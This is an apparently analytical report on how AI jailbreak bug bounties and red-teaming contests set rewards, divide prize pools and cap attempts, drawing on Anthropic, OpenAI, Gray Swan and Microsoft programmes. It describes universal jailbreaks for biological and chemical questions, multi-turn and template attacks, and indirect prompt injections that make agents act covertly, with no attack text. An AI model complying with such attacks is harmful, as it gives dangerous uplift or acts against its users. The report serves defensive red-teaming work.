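Crowd size doesn't explain the difference, since the demonstration attracted more people but fewer estimated hours. Chance might explain some of it. If universal jailbreaks turned up at the same rate per hour in both events, one in 3,700 hours would mean an average of about 1.3 in 4,720 hours, and the probability of finding none would be about 28%. Counting the borderline jailbreak as well lowers that probability to about 8%.

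The classifiers probably differed too. The prototype in the first bounty would have refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, and a filter that refuses that much is much harder to get past. Anthropic had since built an updated version that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. The demonstration most likely used that version, because both covered chemical weapons.

However, Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of prompts from the first bounty against classifiers improved in the same way, and fewer attacks succeeded than against the prototype. This is weak evidence that the improved system was stronger, because participants had written those prompts to beat the prototype and nobody had yet had a chance to adapt to the new system.

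Feedback seems at least as important. Participants in the first bounty had to submit a report before learning which answers had passed, and could then revise it once. In the demonstration, participants could check an answer with the grader, change something and check again. Anthropic says this feedback loop was tighter than that of a real attacker, who would have to test the instructions in practice. The levels also divided the goal into smaller steps, so participants knew how close they were. Errors in the grader mattered little, since Anthropic found that rerunning it properly would have changed only 0.26% of results.

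We can't tell from the two events how much each of these things contributed, because nearly everything changed at once. The result "no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours" depends on the contest's rules as well as the system. With instant grading, the same crowd might well have found a universal jailbreak for the same classifier.

### How Anthropic changed what it pays for

Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $25,000 for its second vetted round in May 2025. Anthropic (2025) said it kept the round invite-only so it could give timely feedback on submissions. When the round ended, participants moved on to a programme for the new Claude Opus 4 model.

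*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports how four generations of classifiers fared in these later programmes. It counts an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if the attack gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gives.

| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Of these, answered all eight |
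|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier reading question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap first screen, stronger second classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| First screen reading the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Sixteen of the 21 high-risk vulnerabilities worked on fewer than all eight questions. If Anthropic had paid only for complete success, the people who found those sixteen would have had little reason to report them. Anthropic would then have had no reports on its two newest systems, even though six attacks had worked on most of the questions.

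Anthropic changed its rules before testing the last two systems. It raised the maximum reward to $35,000, paid more for universal jailbreaks and paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions. It also introduced a "strong pass" for answers with at least 75% of the detail of an unguarded model, and multiplied the reward by 1.05 for each additional strong pass. If the multipliers compound, eight strong passes raise a payment by nearly half. The new rules address both problems with the first bounty by giving participants a reason to keep improving an answer after it passes and by paying less for narrow attacks.

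Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their rubrics, to practise on. Cunningham and colleagues found that this improved the quality of submissions. Participants can tune a technique to any questions they can see, so keeping some hidden helps an organiser identify techniques that work on the practice questions but aren't universal.

No one won the higher reward for a universal jailbreak. This is weak evidence about the reward's effect, because the classifiers and questions changed at the same time. Universal jailbreaks were possible on the third system, since expert red teamers outside the bounty found some with considerable effort and automated tools.

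The definition of "universal" has also varied. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on the vast majority of questions in a subject, and Cunningham and colleagues as one that works on a majority, but both look for an answer to every question when they report results. Anthropic's current programme requires a technique that works across "a wide range" of questions and leaves the decision to the company's sole discretion. A red teamer who gets the model to answer six of eight questions can't tell from these terms what the result is worth.

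### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has used a stricter criterion. Its bounties ask for one prompt that gets every question answered "from a clean chat without prompting moderation".

| | GPT-5 (August 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Standing programme (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Ten, biology and chemistry | Five, biology | A predefined biosafety challenge |
| One prompt for all questions | $25,000, first only | $25,000, first only | $50,000 |
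| Several prompts that together answer all | $10,000, first team only | No fixed award | No fixed award |
| Partial success | At OpenAI's discretion | At OpenAI's discretion | At OpenAI's discretion |

The terms come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) and July 2026 announcement. The GPT-5.5 bounty covered the model only in Codex Desktop, a coding application. OpenAI doubled the bounty's reward in July and ended testing on 27 July, after which the standing programme covered only GPT-5.6. OpenAI has since raised its rewards for software flaws too. Pogorelec reported in November 2026 that OpenAI could pay up to $172,000, including bonuses, for an exceptional critical flaw, more than three times the July reward for a universal biology jailbreak.

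Each part of the criterion rules out a class of attack. Starting from a clean chat excludes techniques that lead the model towards a forbidden answer over many messages, which participants in Anthropic's first bounty commonly used. The moderation condition excludes attacks that get all the answers but set off an alarm, which makes sense if OpenAI would respond by quickly banning the user.

Reducing the list from ten questions to five probably made the prize easier to win. If a technique has an independent 80% chance on each question, it clears ten questions 11% of the time and five questions 33% of the time. In practice, questions differ a lot in difficulty. In Anthropic's first bounty, more than 30 of the 85 reports contained an answer to the easiest question and only four contained an answer to the hardest, so at most four could have answered all ten. The choice of the hardest question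 may matter more than the length of the list.

The $10,000 award for several prompts is the most interesting thing OpenAI has removed. A red teamer with five prompts that each answer one question has extracted everything on the list, and those prompts would serve a real attacker with the same five questions as well as a universal prompt would. Five narrow prompts may fail on a sixth question, while a universal one probably wouldn't. That justifies a smaller award, but not leaving the amount entirely to discretion.

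### What four questions out of five are worth

Suppose a participant in the GPT-5.5 bounty has a prompt that gets the model to answer four of the five questions. The rules don't guarantee an award for it. The participant can report it now and hope for a discretionary award, or keep it private and work on the fifth question.

Reporting an incomplete attack now makes the participant less likely to win the full prize, because OpenAI may use the report to strengthen its safeguards. Suppose the participant has a 20% chance of solving the fifth question if they keep the prompt private and a 5% chance if they report it. With a $25,000 prize, reporting lowers their expected winnings by 15% of $25,000, or $3,750, so it pays only if they expect a larger partial award. With a $50,000 prize, the loss is $7,500. Raising the top prize without raising partial awards therefore encourages people to withhold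 incomplete attacks for longer.

Participants who give up on the fifth question will report the prompt if they expect the award to be worth the trouble of writing it up. Confidentiality agreements prevent them from publishing it for credit instead. If they don't report it, OpenAI would still have the conversations on its servers, but it would have to work out which ones mattered.

Partial credit solves this but has a drawback. The table compares three ways of paying up to $25,000 for five questions. The amounts are only examples, since neither company publishes its full reward scale.

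| Questions answered | All or nothing | Equal steps | Rising steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $10,000 | $4,000 |
| 3 | $0 | $15,000 | $9,000 |
| 4 | $0 | $20,000 | $16,000 |
| 5 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| *Gain from the fifth* | *$25,000* | *$5,000* | *$9,000* |

All-or-nothing payment gives someone who has answered four questions the strongest reason to continue, but gives a newcomer the weakest reason to start. Someone who expects a 5% chance of answering all five questions and a 25% chance of getting stuck at four would expect to earn $1,250 on average under all-or-nothing payment. With rising steps, that person would expect at least $5,250 on average and have a much lower risk of earning nothing.

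Equal steps have the opposite weakness, paying well for easy questions and little for finishing, although the last question is usually the hardest. They can also be expensive. If each of the ten questions in Anthropic's first bounty had been worth $1,500, the 30-odd answers to the easiest one would have cost more than $45,000, about half of what the company paid out.

Rising steps seem to be the best compromise, and Anthropic's changes to its scale went in that direction. The steps would work better if the amounts were public, because participants can't respond to a reward whose size they have to guess. An organiser should also let people add to an earlier report, so that someone who submits four answers today can still claim the difference in reward after solving the fifth.

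### How often an attack has to work

OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, covers agents that attackers can hijack or that take harmful actions, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around its account restrictions. It pays up to $7,500 for consistently reproducible, high-severity problems, according to SecurityWeek. OpenAI will also consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix.

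Staff can misjudge whether an attack meets the 50% rule for hijacked agents. If they try an attack ten times and require five successes, one with a true success rate of 50% will fail the test 38% of the time, and one with a true rate of 30% will pass 15% of the time. An organiser that sets such a threshold should therefore say how many times it will test each attack and accept the participant's own logs as further evidence.

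The right threshold also depends on what happens to the attacker after a failed attempt. An attacker who can retry unnoticed hardly needs a reliable attack. If a single failure alerts the victim or gets the account banned, an attack that works 5% of the time is much less useful. An organiser could pay the full reward for attacks that work more than 50% of the time and a reduced one for less reliable attacks, except those that would do exceptional damage.

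Anthropic's first bounty shows that an attack can be verified without repeating it. Participants had to submit their message IDs. If a report passed on at least two questions, staff used the IDs to retrieve the exact exchanges and grade them again. This check establishes whether the model gave the answer, but not how often it would do so. Any developer that hosts the model can use this method, though it is less practical when the harm occurs in someone else's inbox or browser.

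### The June 2026 critique and the case for a narrow scope

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* criticises OpenAI's public bounty for excluding rare failures, paying little and revealing almost nothing about its decisions. The sources support much of this criticism but differ on some details.

The post applies the 50% rule to all safety reports, but OpenAI's announcement applies it only to reports of hijacked agents. The more detailed rules, which the post quotes, also accept "partial or probabilistic exploits" when the impact is high and the researcher can show that the result wasn't a fluke. Some rare failures can therefore qualify, but a researcher who reads only the announcement could easily think that none do.

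The post also dates the programme to July 2025, but OpenAI announced its launch on 25 March 2026. On that basis, the six rewards came in about three months, not eleven. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the security bounty had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and late March 2026, or about 12 a month. The safety bounty's rate was roughly two a month. That is low, but not as low as the post suggests, and the programme was new and had a narrower scope.

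The payout figures are plausible. A few days after the launch, the technology news site DIGIT found two rewards averaging $500 on Bugcrowd's page. The post's later three-month average of $250 equals the minimum, so every payment in that period must have been the minimum. Both averages can be right only if the first rewards were more than three months old when the author checked. Small payments aren't limited to safety reports, since DIGIT gives a recent average of $590.95 for OpenAI's security bounty.

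The complaint about transparency is the strongest of the three. Outsiders can't tell whether the minimum payments reflect minor problems or harsh grading. The post proposes publishing examples of accepted and rejected reports, with reasons and amounts, while withholding details that would help attackers. This would also help researchers avoid work that OpenAI won't pay for. Even a list of categories, severity grades and payments would help, and it would be hard to use in an attack.

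The post also recommends that every developer pay for jailbreaks that reveal dangerous information, and for almost any other weakness that could cause substantial harm. OpenAI wants to pay only for bugs it can fix, and according to the rules quoted in the post, it considers problems with model content too complex for traditional security fixes. Staff time also matters because somebody has to read every report.

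Sharma and colleagues give another reason to focus on universal jailbreaks. They worry mainly about people without expertise, who would need reliable, detailed help with nearly every step of a long process and couldn't spot a wrong answer. Their illustrative model uses the best participant's result to give an attacker a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the attacker would get detailed answers to every step of a ten-step process only 0.6% of the time.

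That argument is weaker for an attacker who already has most of the knowledge and needs help with a single step. It also assumes that people don't keep trying different jailbreaks until one works. A narrow scope is a sensible way to spend a limited budget on one important threat, but narrower jailbreaks may still be harmful.

Developers can accept more kinds of report than they pay for. Since May 2025, Anthropic has let people report universal jailbreaks for biological threats that they find on social media and other public platforms, but it doesn't promise a reward. This costs little and should bring in some attacks that are already circulating, but it gives people no financial reason to search for new ones.

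## Dividing a prize pool: first finder, rank, or payment per break

How an organiser divides a contest's fixed prize pool affects which targets people attack, how soon they submit, and whether they keep searching after their first success. A target is one forbidden behaviour on one model, such as a particular model disclosing another patient's medical records.

### How participants respond to each rule

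The simplest rule gives the whole prize to one winner. Willison, in *0xfreysa/agent*, reports that 195 participants sent 482 messages to Freysa, the AI agent in the pay-per-message game, before one of them won the entire pot of about $45,000. In such a race, anyone with a working attack should use it at once. If the organiser rewards the best entry at a deadline, it makes sense to hold attacks back until then, because submitting early earns nothing extra and may show rivals what they have to beat. Under both versions, people who think they can't win give up, including some who might have found a weakness that the winner missed.

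Ranked prizes keep more people in the contest. Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024) offered $4,000, $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000 for the top four places. A participant's incentive depends on the value of moving up one place, which here is $1,000 from fifth place upwards and nothing below that. Someone who expects to finish twelfth therefore has no financial reason to continue. Participants can still benefit from hoarding, because hiding a lead gives rivals less reason to catch up.

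An organiser can also divide the pool equally among all breaks. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* gives the example of $15,000 divided among 3,000 breaks, or $5 each. Every additional break slightly lowers the value of the others, but a participant with a small share of the total still earns about $5 more for each new break, however easy it was. The best strategy is therefore to find one template that works and copy it to as many targets as possible, starting with the weakest.

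The organiser can encourage people to spread out by paying only for the first break of each target. Suppose each target carries a $300 prize. If ten equally skilled people attack an easy target, each can expect to earn $30. A target that takes five times as long but attracts nobody else is worth $300, or $60 for the same amount of work, so people have a reason to look for targets that others have neglected. The LLMail-Inject contest had a milder version of this rule, with bonus points for early solutions and for levels that few teams solved (Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025)). However, paying only for first breaks gives nobody a reason to find a second way of breaking a target, and the first way is often the easiest.

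Prizes for being first also make people rush. Gray Swan's first contest, in September and October 2024, offered $40,000 in prizes and drew 631 participants, who made 100,000 attempts and 10,000 submissions (Gray Swan, 2024). One participant recalls in a blog post, *Gray Swan AI*, that each first break earned a prize during the opening sprint, so everyone raced to break as many models as possible on topics they might never have touched before. The writer lived in Puerto Rico, where power cuts were common, so a prize for speed partly rewarded people for having reliable electricity.

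The *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, run by the mobile operators' association GSMA, breaks ties by the share of each participant's submissions that succeeded, then by speed if those shares are equal. The first tiebreaker rewards people for checking an attack before they submit it, though it could also discourage them from submitting one they doubt will work.

Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33*, a small contest at the 2025 DEF CON hacker conference, paid for originality instead. It offered four prizes of $250 for submissions that impressed its judges, on the principle that more interesting attacks were better. Participants do best in such a contest by trying something their rivals wouldn't. But the organiser needs judges who can recognise an unusual attack, and participants can't easily predict what the judges will like.

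Organisers offer beginners' prizes in the hope that newcomers will come back and get better. A newcomer who can earn $100 for a first break has reason to look for the easiest one, and the developer will probably learn nothing new from it. The organiser also has to stop experienced people from opening new accounts to collect the money.

### One large prize or several

Economists often model a contest as a lottery in which each participant's chance of winning equals their share of everybody's effort. Suppose the prize is *V*, a participant spends effort worth *x*, and the others together spend *X*. The participant's expected profit is

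*V* × *x* / (*x* + *X*) − *x*

With *n* equally able participants, each does best to spend *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*², so together they spend *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*. The table shows the results for a $10,000 prize. Its last column adds the separate assumption that each person has an independent 2% chance of thinking of some rare attack, however hard they work.

| Entrants | Effort per person | Total effort | Chance that somebody thinks of the rare attack |
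|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,500 | $5,000 | 4% |
| 10 | $900 | $9,000 | 18% |
| 100 | $99 | $9,900 | 87% |

Going from ten entrants to 100 cuts each person's effort by almost 90% and hardly changes the total effort, but it makes the organiser much more likely to learn about the rare attack. The last column overstates this chance, because people who learn from the same online guides tend to have the same ideas.

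Terwiesch and Xu (2008) formalized this argument in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, using a model in which a solution's quality depends on expertise, effort and chance. They showed that a larger crowd produces a more diverse set of solutions, which reduces the harm from lower effort and sometimes outweighs it. Earlier economists had treated the loss of effort as a reason to keep contests small. Terwiesch and Xu also found that people work harder when the prize depends on the quality of the solution than when it is fixed. Anthropic's higher payments for more detailed answers are an example of a prize that depends on quality.

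Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) tested the trade-off in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, using 9,661 contests covering 645 problems on the programming platform TopCoder. Several groups of competitors worked separately on the same problem, so the researchers could compare groups of different sizes. They treated a problem as more uncertain if it drew on more areas of knowledge, because competitors find it harder to tell in advance which approach to such a problem will work.

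As predicted, adding competitors weakened everyone's incentive to work hard but made an exceptional solution more likely. The lost effort outweighed the benefit of a wider search on straightforward problems, but the reverse was true on uncertain ones. Uncertainty also reduced the loss of effort, presumably because weaker competitors have a better chance when luck matters more.

This suggests admitting many people to a contest for a universal jailbreak on a well-protected model, where nobody knows which approach might work. A contest to find more examples of a known weakness would benefit less from a large crowd. However, TopCoder's problems are short and have clear right answers, so the study is better evidence for the direction of these effects on AI attacks than for their size.

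Whether to offer one prize or several depends partly on how hard it is for participants to put in extra hours. *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2001) shows that a single prize produces the most total effort if each additional hour is no harder to give than the last. If each additional hour is harder, several prizes can be better. Additional hours probably do get harder for most red teamers, who give up free evenings first and sleep or paid work later. A single prize pushes the strongest few to give up sleep or paid work, and gives everyone else little reason to give up even their free evenings.

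The best way to divide the pool also depends on what the organiser wants. If a developer only needs to know whether a universal jailbreak exists, one winning entry is enough, so a large single prize makes sense. If it wants a range of attacks to train its next safety filter on, the twentieth-best entry can also be useful as long as it differs from the others, but a single prize gives that entrant no reason to finish it.

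### Several leaderboards at once: the contest of March and April 2025

Gray Swan combined most of these rules in a contest that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The main sponsor was the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also contributed. Participants attacked AI agents with simulated tools, and Gray Swan released new behaviours in four waves. It divided the $171,800 pool as follows:

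| Prize | Total | How participants earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Rank by number of breaks | $86,000 | Top 40 in each of the first two waves, top 60 in the third, top 100 overall |
| Share per break | $45,000 | Three pools of $15,000, each divided equally among breaks |
| First breaks | $25,800 | $300 for being first to break every behaviour in a wave on one model |
| Over-refusals | $10,000 | $500 for each of the 20 people who found the most harmless requests that models refused |
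| Beginners | $5,000 | $100 for each of the first 50 new users with a break |

Participants could score only one break per behaviour on each model, and speed decided ties. The top ten were also eligible for fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the institute.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the contest, reports almost 2,000 participants, about 1.8 million attempts and more than 62,000 breaks. The contest covered 22 models and 44 behaviours, and participants broke every model on every behaviour.

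Only 161 people, about 8% of participants, received money, according to Gray Swan (2025). One reason is that participants had to earn at least $100 across all prizes before Gray Swan paid them, although smaller amounts carried over to later contests. Only the first 15,000 breaks counted towards the per-break payments. If that limit applied to each pool, a break was worth as little as $1, and someone with 60 breaks and no other prize could have earned too little to withdraw. The minimum will have excluded many occasional participants, even though the per-break payments appeared to reward everyone who succeeded.

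The top five participants all finished with 924 breaks, so speed alone determined who won the $2,000 first prize and who won $1,000 for fifth place. They had probably broken everything that counted towards the ranking, because 924 is exactly 44 behaviours times 21 models. Gray Swan added two models late, which may explain why the total isn't 968.

These five people each won between $3,659 and $9,262 in total, even though they had broken the same number of targets. The highest earner came fourth and the lowest fifth, and the prizes for those two places differed by only $250. An over-refusal prize could have added at most $500. Most of the gap must therefore have come from prizes that favoured breaking targets early, such as the wave rankings and the first-break bounties. A developer gains little from hearing about a weakness a day earlier, so those several thousand dollars could probably have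 been better spent.

The rule of one scoring break per target seems to have worked better. Participants had 118,905 chats with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the most robust models, and 76,228 with Llama 3.3 70B, the least robust. Harder targets take more attempts, but without the rule, people who wanted to maximise their breaks could have kept attacking Llama.

An organiser could steer people more strongly towards hard targets by giving each target its own pot, say $100, shared among everyone who breaks that target. The table compares this with a flat $1 per break, using the numbers of breaks and attempts from the contest.

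| | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that succeeded | 6.49% | 1.61% |
| Average breaks per behaviour | 113 | 44 |
| Payment per break from a $100 pot | $0.89 | $2.29 |
| *Value of an attempt at $1 per break* | *6.5 cents* | *1.6 cents* |
| *Value of an attempt with pots* | *5.8 cents* | *3.7 cents* |

At a flat price, an attempt on the weak model is worth four times as much as one on the strong model. With separate pots it is worth only about one and a half times as much, and the difference would shrink further as people moved to the strong model. The organiser doesn't need to know in advance which targets are hard, because the number of people who break each target determines the price.

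Separate pots would not stop people from copying one template across targets. Gray Swan addressed repetition in its over-refusal category, where each participant's entries had to be "meaningfully distinct", regardless of model or behaviour. The rules had no such requirement for breaks, and applying one would have required much more judgement because the contest produced tens of thousands of them.

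### A few people find most of the breaks

In the 2025 contest, the top ten participants made 8,955 scoring breaks, about 14% of the total, and received $53,712, about 31% of the money. Their share of breaks understates how far ahead they were, because each participant could score at most 924 breaks, which limited any ten people to 9,240, or 15% of the total.

Gray Swan's later contest on indirect prompt injection also depended heavily on a few people. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people competed for $40,000 over three weeks. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in the final response to the user. Participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them and achieved 8,648 breaks across 13 models and 41 scenarios. The success rate per attempt ranged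 from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues describe contributions as following a Pareto distribution, in which a few people account for much of the total. They conclude that these skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. This makes contests harder to compare, because the success rate may fall if several of the best participants stay away, even though no model has become more robust.

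Comparisons between models within the contest are somewhat safer. Most models attracted between 130 and 160 attackers, and there was no clear correlation between a model's success rate and how many people attacked it. But the number of attackers doesn't measure their skill. An organiser could check how much a few people affected the ranking by recalculating each model's success rate without the ten most productive participants. If the order of the models changes a lot, the ranking depends on where those few people spent their time.

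Many participants never break a model. In one set of Arena figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 1,179 of 4,508 red teamers (26%) had at least one break. It is unclear which contests these figures cover, so they are only a rough guide.

Even successful participants may earn little for their time. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* describes Kameron Bettridge, a security engineer who entered more than 1,000 challenges on Gray Swan's platform in almost a year and earned $10,000, less than $10 per challenge. He began jailbreaking models for fun and later came to think the testing was important. Participants like him would probably take part under many ways of dividing the money, although the division could affect which targets they choose.

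### Why a cheap break isn't necessarily a valuable one

The prize pools work out to about $2.80 per break in the 2025 contest and $4.60 in the later one, far less than the thousands of dollars that developers offer for a universal jailbreak. These averages count every break equally, which the organisers didn't do when they chose attacks for their benchmarks, the standard sets of attacks for testing other models.

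| | 2025 contest | Later contest |
|---|---|---|
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Breaks | about 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Cost per break | $2.80 | $4.60 |
| Attacks kept for the benchmark | 4,700 | 2,679 |
| Cost per attack kept | $37 | $15 |

For the 2025 benchmark, the researchers applied a stricter automated judge and then kept up to five attacks per behaviour and model. Dziemian and colleagues kept up to nine. Because the limits differ, $37 and $15 aren't directly comparable, but these figures show that the contest with the cheaper breaks didn't necessarily produce useful attacks more cheaply.

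A break may also be a copy of another one. Researchers who analysed the 2025 contest grouped near-identical prompts and found templates that worked on many behaviours and models with only minimal changes. One template succeeded on 58%, 50% and 45% of the 44 behaviours on three Gemini models, and on 33% on each of two other models, which comes to about 96 combinations of behaviour and model. Under the contest's scoring rule, a participant could have claimed all 96 as separate breaks, worth about $270 at $2.80 each. The developers would have learned only one technique, and a filter that blocked it might stop all 96.

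The later contest's figures don't exclude such copies either. Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicates only when the text, model and behaviour were all identical, so changing one character made an attack count as new. They found universal strategies that transferred across 21 of the 41 scenarios.

Copies still have some value. If the same template works on models from five companies, each company needs to know, and the result suggests that the models share a weakness.

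The cost per break also depends on how hard the target is. The company Stormrae ran a contest in which participants tried to get money out of a single AI agent. It reports in a press release that 14,959 people submitted 64,526 prompts and that the five who succeeded shared more than $28,000 (Stormrae, 2026). That is about $5,600 per break, or 2,000 times the cost in Gray Swan's 2025 contest. This doesn't mean each break was 2,000 times as useful, because the agent may have been much harder to break and the pot would have cost the same if only one person had succeeded.

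Prize money is also only part of what a contest costs. In 2025 the UK institute handled all the manual appeals, and Gray Swan built the simulated environments and ran the automated judges. More than nine-tenths of the participants earned nothing, so the cost would be very different for an organiser that had to pay everyone by the hour.

For some purposes, the number of attempts matters more than the number of breaks. NIST, the US standards agency, describes these contests as a way to assess how secure AI systems are under adversarial pressure. Failed attempts also help with that assessment. The 2025 contest cost less than 10 cents per attempt, and the later one cost about 15 cents.

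### Paying for the shortest prompt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) based a prize on a property of the attack. They paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt, and a rival could take the prize with a shorter one.

A prize for the shortest successful prompt gives people a reason to attack a target that somebody else has already broken, which a first-break prize doesn't. It also needs no judging panel, since anyone can measure a prompt's length. The winning prompts are likely to contain little padding, so a developer can more easily see which part makes the attack succeed. Short attacks may also be more practical where space is limited, such as in a product review that an agent will read.

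However, the rule rewards brevity rather than novelty. Once someone has a working prompt, the easiest way to win is to delete as many words as possible while keeping it working. If rivals can see the leading prompt, they can do this without finding an attack themselves. Showing them only its length is better for variety, because they know what they have to beat but still need their own attack. Either way, a completely new technique that needs a long prompt earns nothing.

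The rule also weakens the incentive to make the first break. Suppose ten rivals each have a 10% chance of finding a shorter prompt before the deadline. The current leader keeps the prize only 35% of the time, so the $200 is worth about $70 on average. The leader can improve those odds by waiting to submit the prompt until the last moment, when nobody has time to respond.

Since any reduction wins the full amount, someone with a much shorter prompt can also reveal it in stages, removing just enough each time to retake the lead. An organiser could require each new leader's prompt to be at least 10% shorter than the last. Going from 500 tokens to 50 would then take at most 21 changes of leader. The organiser could also pay separately for the first break, so that the person who discovers an attack still earns something if someone else shortens it.

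### The $300,000 contest of October and November 2026

Gray Swan's prize pools have varied a lot since 2025. Its *Dangerous Reasoning Challenge* offered $20,000 in May 2025, and its *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge* (2025) offered $100,000 in cash and prizes at the end of that year. The contest on indirect prompt injection has recurred, with rounds in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

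Indirect Prompt Injection Black, a $300,000 contest that Gray Swan launched on 20 October 2026, is the largest of them. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the prizes. Kahn reports that Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week through 2 November. Participants attacked "production agent harnesses", the software that developers use to run a model and connect it to tools. Reflection AI, whose Beam model was included, calls the contest the most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far.

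Public accounts from the launch give the size of the pool but not how Gray Swan divided it. Neither Kahn's article nor the contest section of Reflection AI's report, which the company wrote while the event was still under way, includes a prize scale. The overview page of Gray Swan's tracker, updated on 2 December, doesn't report separate results for the contest. The page features a later one, Hazard Hunt, which ran from 16 to 27 November with 24 models. Success rates in Hazard Hunt ranged from 0.3% of attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

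Participants in the $300,000 contest would have had to find about 65,000 breaks to match the earlier contest's cost of $4.60 per break. That seems unlikely if realistic harnesses are harder to attack, but a higher cost per break wouldn't by itself mean that the sponsors had wasted their money. To judge that, they would need to know how many different techniques participants found and how many of those worked on more than one product.

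The larger pool may also have to attract people from a smaller group of experts. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents now takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. If only a few dozen people have a realistic chance of winning, prizes that rise steeply with rank will mostly move money among them and give newcomers little reason to start.

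Gray Swan has responded by investing in beginners outside the main contests. Its new platform offers easier challenges that run all the time, training certificates, and a route into professional testing work for top performers. Gray Swan's *Proving Ground* already offered weekly practice and a public record of each participant's results. These programs probably increase the supply of red teamers more than a one-off $100 prize would, because they give people a reason to return the following week after finding an easy first break.

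## Limiting or charging for attempts

Every attempt on a hosted model uses computing time, and every submission may take up a judge's time. If an attempt cost 2 cents to run, the 1.8 million attempts in Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest would have cost $36,000, about a fifth of the prize pool. Organisers can save computing and judging time in five ways. All of them make people try less, but they discourage different attacks.

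| Device | What it protects | Attacks it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on total attempts | The organiser's model budget; realism, if a real attacker would soon lose the account | Attacks that rarely work, gradual refinement, automated search |
| Rate limit, such as one attempt a minute | Servers, and other participants' access to them | Large automated searches |
| Cap on judged submissions only | Judges' time, and hidden tests that people could otherwise probe | Attacks whose success participants can't confirm for themselves |
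| Fee per message | The organiser's budget, because players pay | Exploration, long conversations, anything by people with little money |
| Score reduced by tokens used | Realism, where an attacker has little space | Attacks that need long inputs |

A fixed time slot also caps the number of attempts. In the GSMA challenge, participants spend 25 minutes with one model before rotating to the next, so someone who makes one attempt a minute gets 25 attempts per model.

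### What a cap does to the chance of a break

With a success rate of *p* per attempt, the chance of at least one break in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table applies this formula to the success rates against the most robust model (0.5%) and the least robust one (8.5%) in the indirect-injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Participants made an average of 585 attempts each, spread over all the models.

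| Attempts | Chance of a break at *p* = 0.5% | Chance of a break at *p* = 8.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 59% |
| 25 | 12% | 89% |
| 100 | 39% | over 99% |
| 585 | 95% | over 99% |

A developer could therefore make its model look much stronger just by lowering the cap. According to the formula, one participant in 20 would break the more robust model with ten attempts, but 19 in 20 would break it with 585. A claim that 95% of testers failed means little unless the developer also says how many attempts each tester was allowed.

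A cap matters even more for rare attacks. If an attack turns up once in 100,000 attempts, the 271,588 attempts in that contest would have had a 93% chance of including it. If the organisers had allowed each of the 464 participants only ten attempts, the chance would have been less than 5%.

The formula assumes that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. This is wrong in several ways, one of which is that people differ in skill. Suppose 5% of participants know a method that works one time in ten and the rest have no chance. The average success rate is still 0.5%, but even after 585 attempts each, only 5% of participants will have a break. In Gray Swan's Arena, about a quarter of red teamers had at least one break, which suggests that such differences are large.

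One person's attempts also tend to resemble each other, which makes the formula overstate the value of extra attempts. Somebody who tries fifty wordings of the same bad idea has tested only one idea. Learning has the opposite effect, because people find out from failures which requests a filter blocks, and a success gives them a template that is much more likely to work next time.

Dziemian and colleagues found that the number of breaks rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts on every model. The participants as a group therefore didn't become noticeably more successful or run out of attacks, and a cap that halved the attempts would probably have halved the breaks. It might not have halved the number of techniques, because every copy of a working template counts as another break.

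### Slowing people down: LLMail-Inject

Microsoft set a rate limit in LLMail-Inject, a contest it ran from December 2024 to February 2025, and said this was to give all participants a good experience. Participants sent emails to a simulated mail assistant and tried to make it take an action its user hadn't requested. They could attack 40 levels, each a different combination of scenario, model and defence.

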